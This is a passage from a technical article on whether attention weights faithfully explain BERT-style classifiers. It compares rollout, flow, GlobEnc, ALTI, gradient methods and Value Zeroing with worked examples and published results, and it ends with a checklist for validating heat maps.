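They read the test as evidence that the adversarial weights are not equally good explanations. But the adversarial model for IMDb itself had an F1 of 0.905. Its weights were useless to a network that sees only single words, because the recurrent model had moved the information to other positions. So an accurate classifier can have a heat map that points to uninformative words. The test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, but a model may depend on useless words or ignore useful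 ones.

*Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of the paper for AIhub, cautions against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and recommends testing each task and model separately.

### Which arguments apply to BERT

The mixing of words before attention matters at least as much in BERT, because its last layer attends to vectors that eleven earlier layers have already mixed. BERT's residual connections and many heads also give information other routes to the label that the recurrent classifiers lacked.

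The objection about detached weights is stronger for BERT, because altering attention in its third layer gives the nine later layers vectors they were never trained on. But fixed attention patterns in BERT reduce performance surprisingly little on some tasks, and detachment cannot explain why.

Similar hidden states, however, are a poor reason to expect BERT to tolerate shuffled attention weights, because its transformed vectors differ widely in direction and sometimes in length. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more layers of fine-tuned BERT, accuracy fell substantially, even on single texts. They attribute the difference from recurrent classifiers to BERT computing a separate set of weights for each token it updates.

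The loss shows that BERT cannot work with arbitrary weights, but not that the most heavily weighted tokens contribute most. In the earlier two-token head, which gave 0.9 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.1 to a word, swapping the weights raises the output from 0.218 to 1.802. Shuffling does damage by increasing the contribution of a word that the head had suppressed, even though [SEP] contributed almost nothing. Repeating this in several layers compounds the error.

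The correlation argument is weaker for BERT. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared explanation methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on a recurrent classifier. On DistilBERT, almost none of the methods agreed strongly with one another, whether or not they used attention. Jain and Wallace's argument relied on gradients and leave-one-out agreeing with each other but not with attention. Since the other methods rarely agree strongly with each other on DistilBERT, their low agreement with attention is not evidence against attention in particular.

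The advantage of gradients over attention may not hold in every model. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) ranked tokens by several methods and measured how far the output fell when the top-ranked ones were removed. In simple attention models, the average fall was 0.060 for random rankings, 0.248 for attention and 0.310 for gradients multiplied by the input. In Transformers, it was 0.028, 0.136 and 0.090. Attention beat random order in both groups and beat this gradient method in Transformers. The comparison with Serrano and Smith's results is rough because the gradient methods differ and these averages include questions about images.

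Bibal and colleagues also describe work by Pruthi and colleagues showing that a BERT model's attention can be made to omit tokens that the model still relies on.

Experiments on later language models suggest something similar. Dangal and Shakya tried to shift attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation, with little net effect, and also changed the text itself. In 16 of 21 comparisons on OPT-1.3B, replacing nearby prepositions with newlines reduced the probability of the target word more than replacing the same number of content words, but this never happened in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Prepositions can thus matter to a model even when extra attention to them brings no overall benefit. However, the newlines may have an effect of their own, and estimates from repeated runs differed by up to a factor of two.

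Attention weights can contain usable information even when averaging them gives poor results. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, treat each head's weights as separate evidence and learn from removal experiments how much to rely on each head. In language models, their method identified influential earlier text about as well as methods that need many removals for every new output. Averaging the heads equally, as many heat maps do, has proved unreliable in these models.

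## Other measures of which tokens matter

To find out which input words mattered, researchers have to follow information through all twelve layers. Even an exact description of one attention head would not be enough to rank the words, because the head combines vectors that already mix information from several tokens, and much of the information bypasses the head through the residual connection.

### How much BERT mixes tokens

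Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in pre-trained BERT-base, using 408 pairs of sentences. They calculated how strongly the vector at position j in a given layer, eⱼ, responds to small changes in each input token's starting vector xᵢ. Token i's share is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
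|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The rest comes mostly from nearby tokens, but the vector at each position still contains some information about its original token. A learned linear map could use a last-layer vector to identify the original token among those in the same input 93% of the time.

In their 2021 study, Kobayashi and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that BERT mixes tokens very little. They estimated how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens in a single layer, before the feed-forward network. The answer depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

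| Included in the calculation | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with half the total assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% |

Small contributions from other tokens add up over many layers. If every layer kept 81.2% of a position's old vector, only 8% of the original would be left after twelve layers, close to Brunner and colleagues' 10.7%. The two studies still disagree about the first layer, probably because they combine the other tokens differently. Brunner and colleagues sum the lengths of separate gradients, while Kobayashi and colleagues take the length of one combined vector, in which contributions can cancel. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also objects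 that the old vector is itself a mixture from earlier layers, so a small contribution from other tokens in one layer does not mean that the position still holds mainly its original word.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

The simplest way to follow information through the layers uses only attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two versions. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix of weights, W, and mixing it with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

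A = 0.5W + 0.5I

*Attention rollout* then multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. In an invented two-layer model reading the review "dull", suppose that the rows of A are:

| Updated token | [CLS] | dull | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Layer 1, dull | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Layer 1, [SEP] | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

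Information from "dull" can reach the final [CLS] vector by three routes, one through each position in layer 1. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results: 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.31 for [SEP], although [SEP] has twice the weight of "dull" in layer 2.

*Attention flow* treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from one end to the other. The smallest weight on a route limits that route, so "dull" scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.70 and [SEP] scores 0.55. Flow is much slower to compute than rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for flow. *AtMan* (2023) describes flow as too slow for large language models and notes that earlier researchers had trouble with it even on BERT models.

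Both methods ignore the lengths and directions of the transformed vectors, so they have the same problem with [SEP] that Kobayashi and colleagues found in single heads. The fixed weight of one half for the residual connection is also far from the measured figure. Halving the original vector's share at each of twelve layers leaves 0.02% of it on the direct route, compared with 8% in the estimate above. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets rollout as a description of how attention weights combine, not of how the model's vectors change.

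Neither method uses the output layer, so neither can show which words counted for one label and against another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), a study of image models, notes that rollout estimates what reaches [CLS] regardless of which class scores highest.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the tokens by how much the output changed, and compared this ranking with those from attention. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights in the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, presumably because that layer attends to vectors that do not yet mix information from different tokens.

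The gains of rollout and flow over raw attention almost vanished on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews. The correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the methods make many simplifying assumptions, and they suggest building the same graph from effective attention.

### Whole-layer methods

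Replacing the weights in rollout with the lengths of contributions removes one of these assumptions. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, went further and included almost the whole layer:

1. For each pair of tokens, add up token j's contributions to token i over all heads. If i and j are the same token, add its old vector too.
2. Pass each of these vectors separately through the layer's two normalisation steps. This is possible because normalisation works like multiplication by fixed numbers once the mean and spread of the full vector are known.
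3. Take the lengths of the results, and multiply the matrices of lengths across layers as in rollout.

GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, which is nonlinear and cannot be split exactly into one part per token.

To see which components matter, Modarressi and colleagues added them one at a time in fine-tuned BERT-base. They compared the resulting token rankings with *gradient × input*, a measure explained below:

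| What rollout multiplies | Film reviews (SST-2) | Implication (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Attention weights, half to the residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Attention weights, measured residual shares | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Contribution lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Contribution lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 |
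| The same, plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Standard rollout ranked tokens slightly in reverse. Adding vector lengths and the actual residual connection produced nearly all of the improvement. Including the first normalisation but not the second made the measure much worse, so including more of the model doesn't always help. Each normalisation step multiplies a few of a vector's 768 entries by unusually large or small learned factors, and the second step's factors tend to be small where the first's are large, and vice versa. A measure that stops between the two steps therefore gives those entries far too much influence.

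These correlations measure agreement with gradients, not whether removing the highest-ranked words would change the label.

Ferrando and colleagues use the same decomposition up to the first normalisation, but replace the length. Their method, *ALTI*, measures how close each token's vector Tᵢ(xⱼ) lies to the complete output yᵢ:

cᵢⱼ ∝ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁)

‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so a single very large entry has less influence than it would if the entries were squared. ALTI compares each token's vector with the output, so it takes direction into account, as contribution weights do. It sets a token's score to zero if the vector is too far from the output, and it leaves out the feed-forward network and the second normalisation.

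Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting tokens from the inputs of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the predicted label's probability after deleting the top-ranked 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. *Sufficiency* is the fall when only those tokens remain. ALTI did better than the gradient methods on both measures, on every model and dataset. The gap in comprehensiveness was clear on long reviews but small on short sentences, where most methods find the important words. As in other deletion tests, the probability may fall partly because the shortened texts are strange.

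### Gradient methods

Gradients start from the output and work backwards through the entire model, including the residual connections and feed-forward networks. They can also be specific to a label. Three versions are common, where F is the model's score for the label, xⱼ is token j's starting vector, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry:

| Method | Score for token j |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ‖∂F/∂xⱼ‖ |
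| Gradient × input | ‖∂F/∂xⱼ ⊙ xⱼ‖ |
| Integrated gradients | (xⱼ − bⱼ) ⊙ the average gradient on the way from b to x |

The plain gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes and doesn't account for the size of the token's own vector. Multiplying by the input accounts for that size but still uses the gradient at a single point. Suppose a score rises with an input x up to x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods assign the input zero importance.

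Integrated gradients average the gradient between a baseline b, which stands for missing information, and the actual input, then multiply that average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0 in the same example, the average gradient is 0.5 and the input gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise in the output. The result depends on the baseline, and Ferrando and colleagues used repeated mask tokens for b, with 100 steps from b to the input. They then reduced the 768 entries for each token to one positive number, which doesn't show whether the token supported or opposed the label.

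Recent comparisons mostly favour integrated gradients over rollout. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on sentiment classification. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted words like "wonderful" and "engaging", while rollout often highlighted [CLS], punctuation and common function words. The paper judged these maps by eye, so its finding is about plausibility. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) measured faithfulness by masking tokens, but on Llama-3.1-8B, which is a left-to-right model, unlike BERT. Integrated gradients had higher combined scores than rollout on factual knowledge (14.57 vs. 2.46), reading comprehension (61.61 vs. 28.85) and film reviews (11.12 vs. 7.14).

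### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing, introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, includes the feed-forward network without having to split it into parts. For each layer and each pair of tokens i and j:

1. Run the layer normally and keep token i's new vector, x̃ᵢ.
2. Set token j's value vector to zero in every head that is updating token i. Leave all queries, keys and attention weights as they were.
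3. Run the rest of the layer to get an alternative vector, x̃ᵢ⁽⁻ʲ⁾.
4. Record the cosine distance between the two vectors:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ, x̃ᵢ⁽⁻ʲ⁾)

The score is 0 if the vector points in the same direction without token j. Combining the layers by rollout gives a score for the whole model.

Value Zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed, because changing them would mean testing a different pattern of attention. It therefore does not measure the indirect effect of a token like [SEP], whose large weight keeps other tokens' contributions small.

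A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. The invented head from the first section was updating [CLS] for the review "dull". Suppose that it is the layer's only head and that [CLS] already had the vector (3, 1). Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward network, the new vector is (4.66, 0.78), and each measure divides the credit as follows:

| Measure | [CLS] | dull | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
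| Attention weight | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Weights as used in rollout | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Contribution lengths, with the residual | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| ALTI | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| Value Zeroing | 2% | 88% | 10% |

The contribution of "dull" is (1.20, −0.90), which lowers the second entry of the output. "Dull" gets little credit under ALTI because its contribution lies far from the output. It gets most of the credit under Value Zeroing because removing it changes the output's direction the most. [CLS] scores low on Value Zeroing because its old vector stays in place throughout. All five rows are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

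### Tests on grammatical agreement

The main test of Value Zeroing was the grammar test mentioned earlier. In that test, raw attention was worse than random scores at finding the word that decides a sentence's grammar, and contribution lengths were much better. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on half of the 4,276 sentences, which raised its accuracy to 99%, and used the other half for evaluation.

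Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation to contribution lengths again left the deciding words with almost no credit, as in the GlobEnc experiment. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the deciding word more credit than the other methods of measuring mixing did.

This test assumes that the model uses the word that a linguist would point to. The researchers therefore also replaced each input token with an "unknown" token and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct answer. They compared these effects with each measure, combined over all layers:

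| Measure | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Contribution lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The gradient methods also scored below Value Zeroing. In one published example, they highlighted a noun that would have led to the wrong verb form, while the attention-based measures highlighted [CLS].

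This task limits how high the correlation can go, because only one word matters and the order of the others is close to arbitrary. A measure that always ranked the deciding word first and the rest in random order would have an average correlation of 3/(n + 1) for n tokens, or 0.27 for ten tokens. Value Zeroing's correlation of 0.31 may therefore greatly understate how reliably it finds the deciding word.

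GlobEnc does no better than random scores on this test, although it had a correlation of 0.77 with gradient × input on film reviews. It also does worse than simple contribution lengths, which it was supposed to improve on. The two tests use different tasks and different standards of comparison, so both results could be correct, but a high score on one test does not reliably predict a high score on another.

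Value Zeroing compares whole vectors, so it also counts changes that the output layer ignores. Like rollout, it cannot show whether a word supported or opposed a label. The grammar sentences are short and have one deciding word each. This study did not test long reviews with several damning passages, which are harder.

### A translation test that favours attention

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods and found attention among the best. The researchers tested whether importance maps from a trained "teacher" model help a new "student" model translate. Each map links every word of the translation to the words of the source text. They trained students on 220,000 sentence pairs per language and combined the maps with the attention scores in the part of the student that reads the source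 text.

They measured the results in BLEU, which scores the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. These are the figures for maps from Marian-MT, the smaller of two teachers, when the researchers multiplied the student's scores by the map:

| Source of the map | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
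| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |

Random maps lowered the German–English score to 23.0, so the gains came from what the maps contained. But the teacher was given the correct translation when it produced each map, and the student received the map at test time too. If the column for the third English word is darkest at the German word for "bicycle", the student can predict that the third word is "bicycle". A map can therefore help by revealing part of the correct translation, whether or not the teacher's output depended on the highlighted word.

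Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe this as an idealised setting and treat the scores as relative. In a second version, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations, and attention and Value Zeroing again did best. This version is closer to a test of faithfulness, but the student still received a map computed from the answer. The grammar test instead removes words from the input and records what the same model does without them.

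The student benefited most from maps whose patterns a Transformer can easily learn. The researchers trained another network to predict each method's maps. The better it identified the three highest-scoring source words for each translated word, the higher the student's BLEU score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 across the eight methods. Attention maps come from a Transformer's own attention layers, so they may have an advantage here that is unrelated to faithfulness.

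The ranking of the methods depended on the set-up. In mBART, the larger teacher, attention gave most of its weight to the last source token, much as BERT favours [SEP]. These maps made German–English translation slightly worse under three of the four ways of combining them with the student's scores, while Value Zeroing helped under all four. Adding Marian-MT's attention maps to the cross-attention layers lowered the German–English score from 25.8 to 16.9, the worst result of the eight methods. Scores also depended on the layer, with Gradient × input reaching 33.7 at the input and 37.7 at the encoder's last layer.

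The good result for attention is thus evidence that it carries information about which words are translations of each other. This result does not transfer to BERT classifiers, because their heads attend within a single input and their users usually want to know what a label depended on.

### Checks before showing a heat map

No measure wins on every test, so anyone who plans to show a heat map needs to test it on their own model and texts. The following checks are cheap compared with training the model:

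1. **Write the caption first.** It should name the measure, the layers and heads, the token being updated, and any tokens left out. If the caption says that the words "led to" a label, a map of raw weights from one layer cannot support it.
2. **Remove the darkest words.** Mask, say, the three darkest words in each of a few hundred texts and record the fall in the label's score. Do the same with three random words and with the three lightest. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which compares explanation methods on BERT-base, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, tests removal in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. If the darkest words matter no more than random ones, the map should not go out as an explanation.
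3. **Check that the model can handle the removal.** Run the fully masked test that Madsen and colleagues used on RoBERTa. If the classifier does worse than always guessing the most common label, fine-tune it on partly masked texts before trusting the previous check.
4. **Try cases with a known answer.** The agreement sentences are one example. For a review classifier, take neutral texts, insert one strongly negative word, and keep the cases where the label changes. The map should find that word more often than random scores do.
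5. **Treat special tokens separately.** Dropping [SEP] and rescaling the rest can make a map look sensible without making it more accurate. Test the ranking among ordinary words, and report how much of the total went to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation.
6. **Compare two labels.** If the map would look the same whichever label the model had chosen, as with rollout, it cannot show which words counted in favour of the label. A signed gradient method or direct removal is a better choice for that.
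7. **Compare a second measure.** If Value Zeroing and integrated gradients highlight different words, use removal to find out which words the label depends on in that text. For a single important decision, it is often simplest to skip the map and report the removal results themselves.
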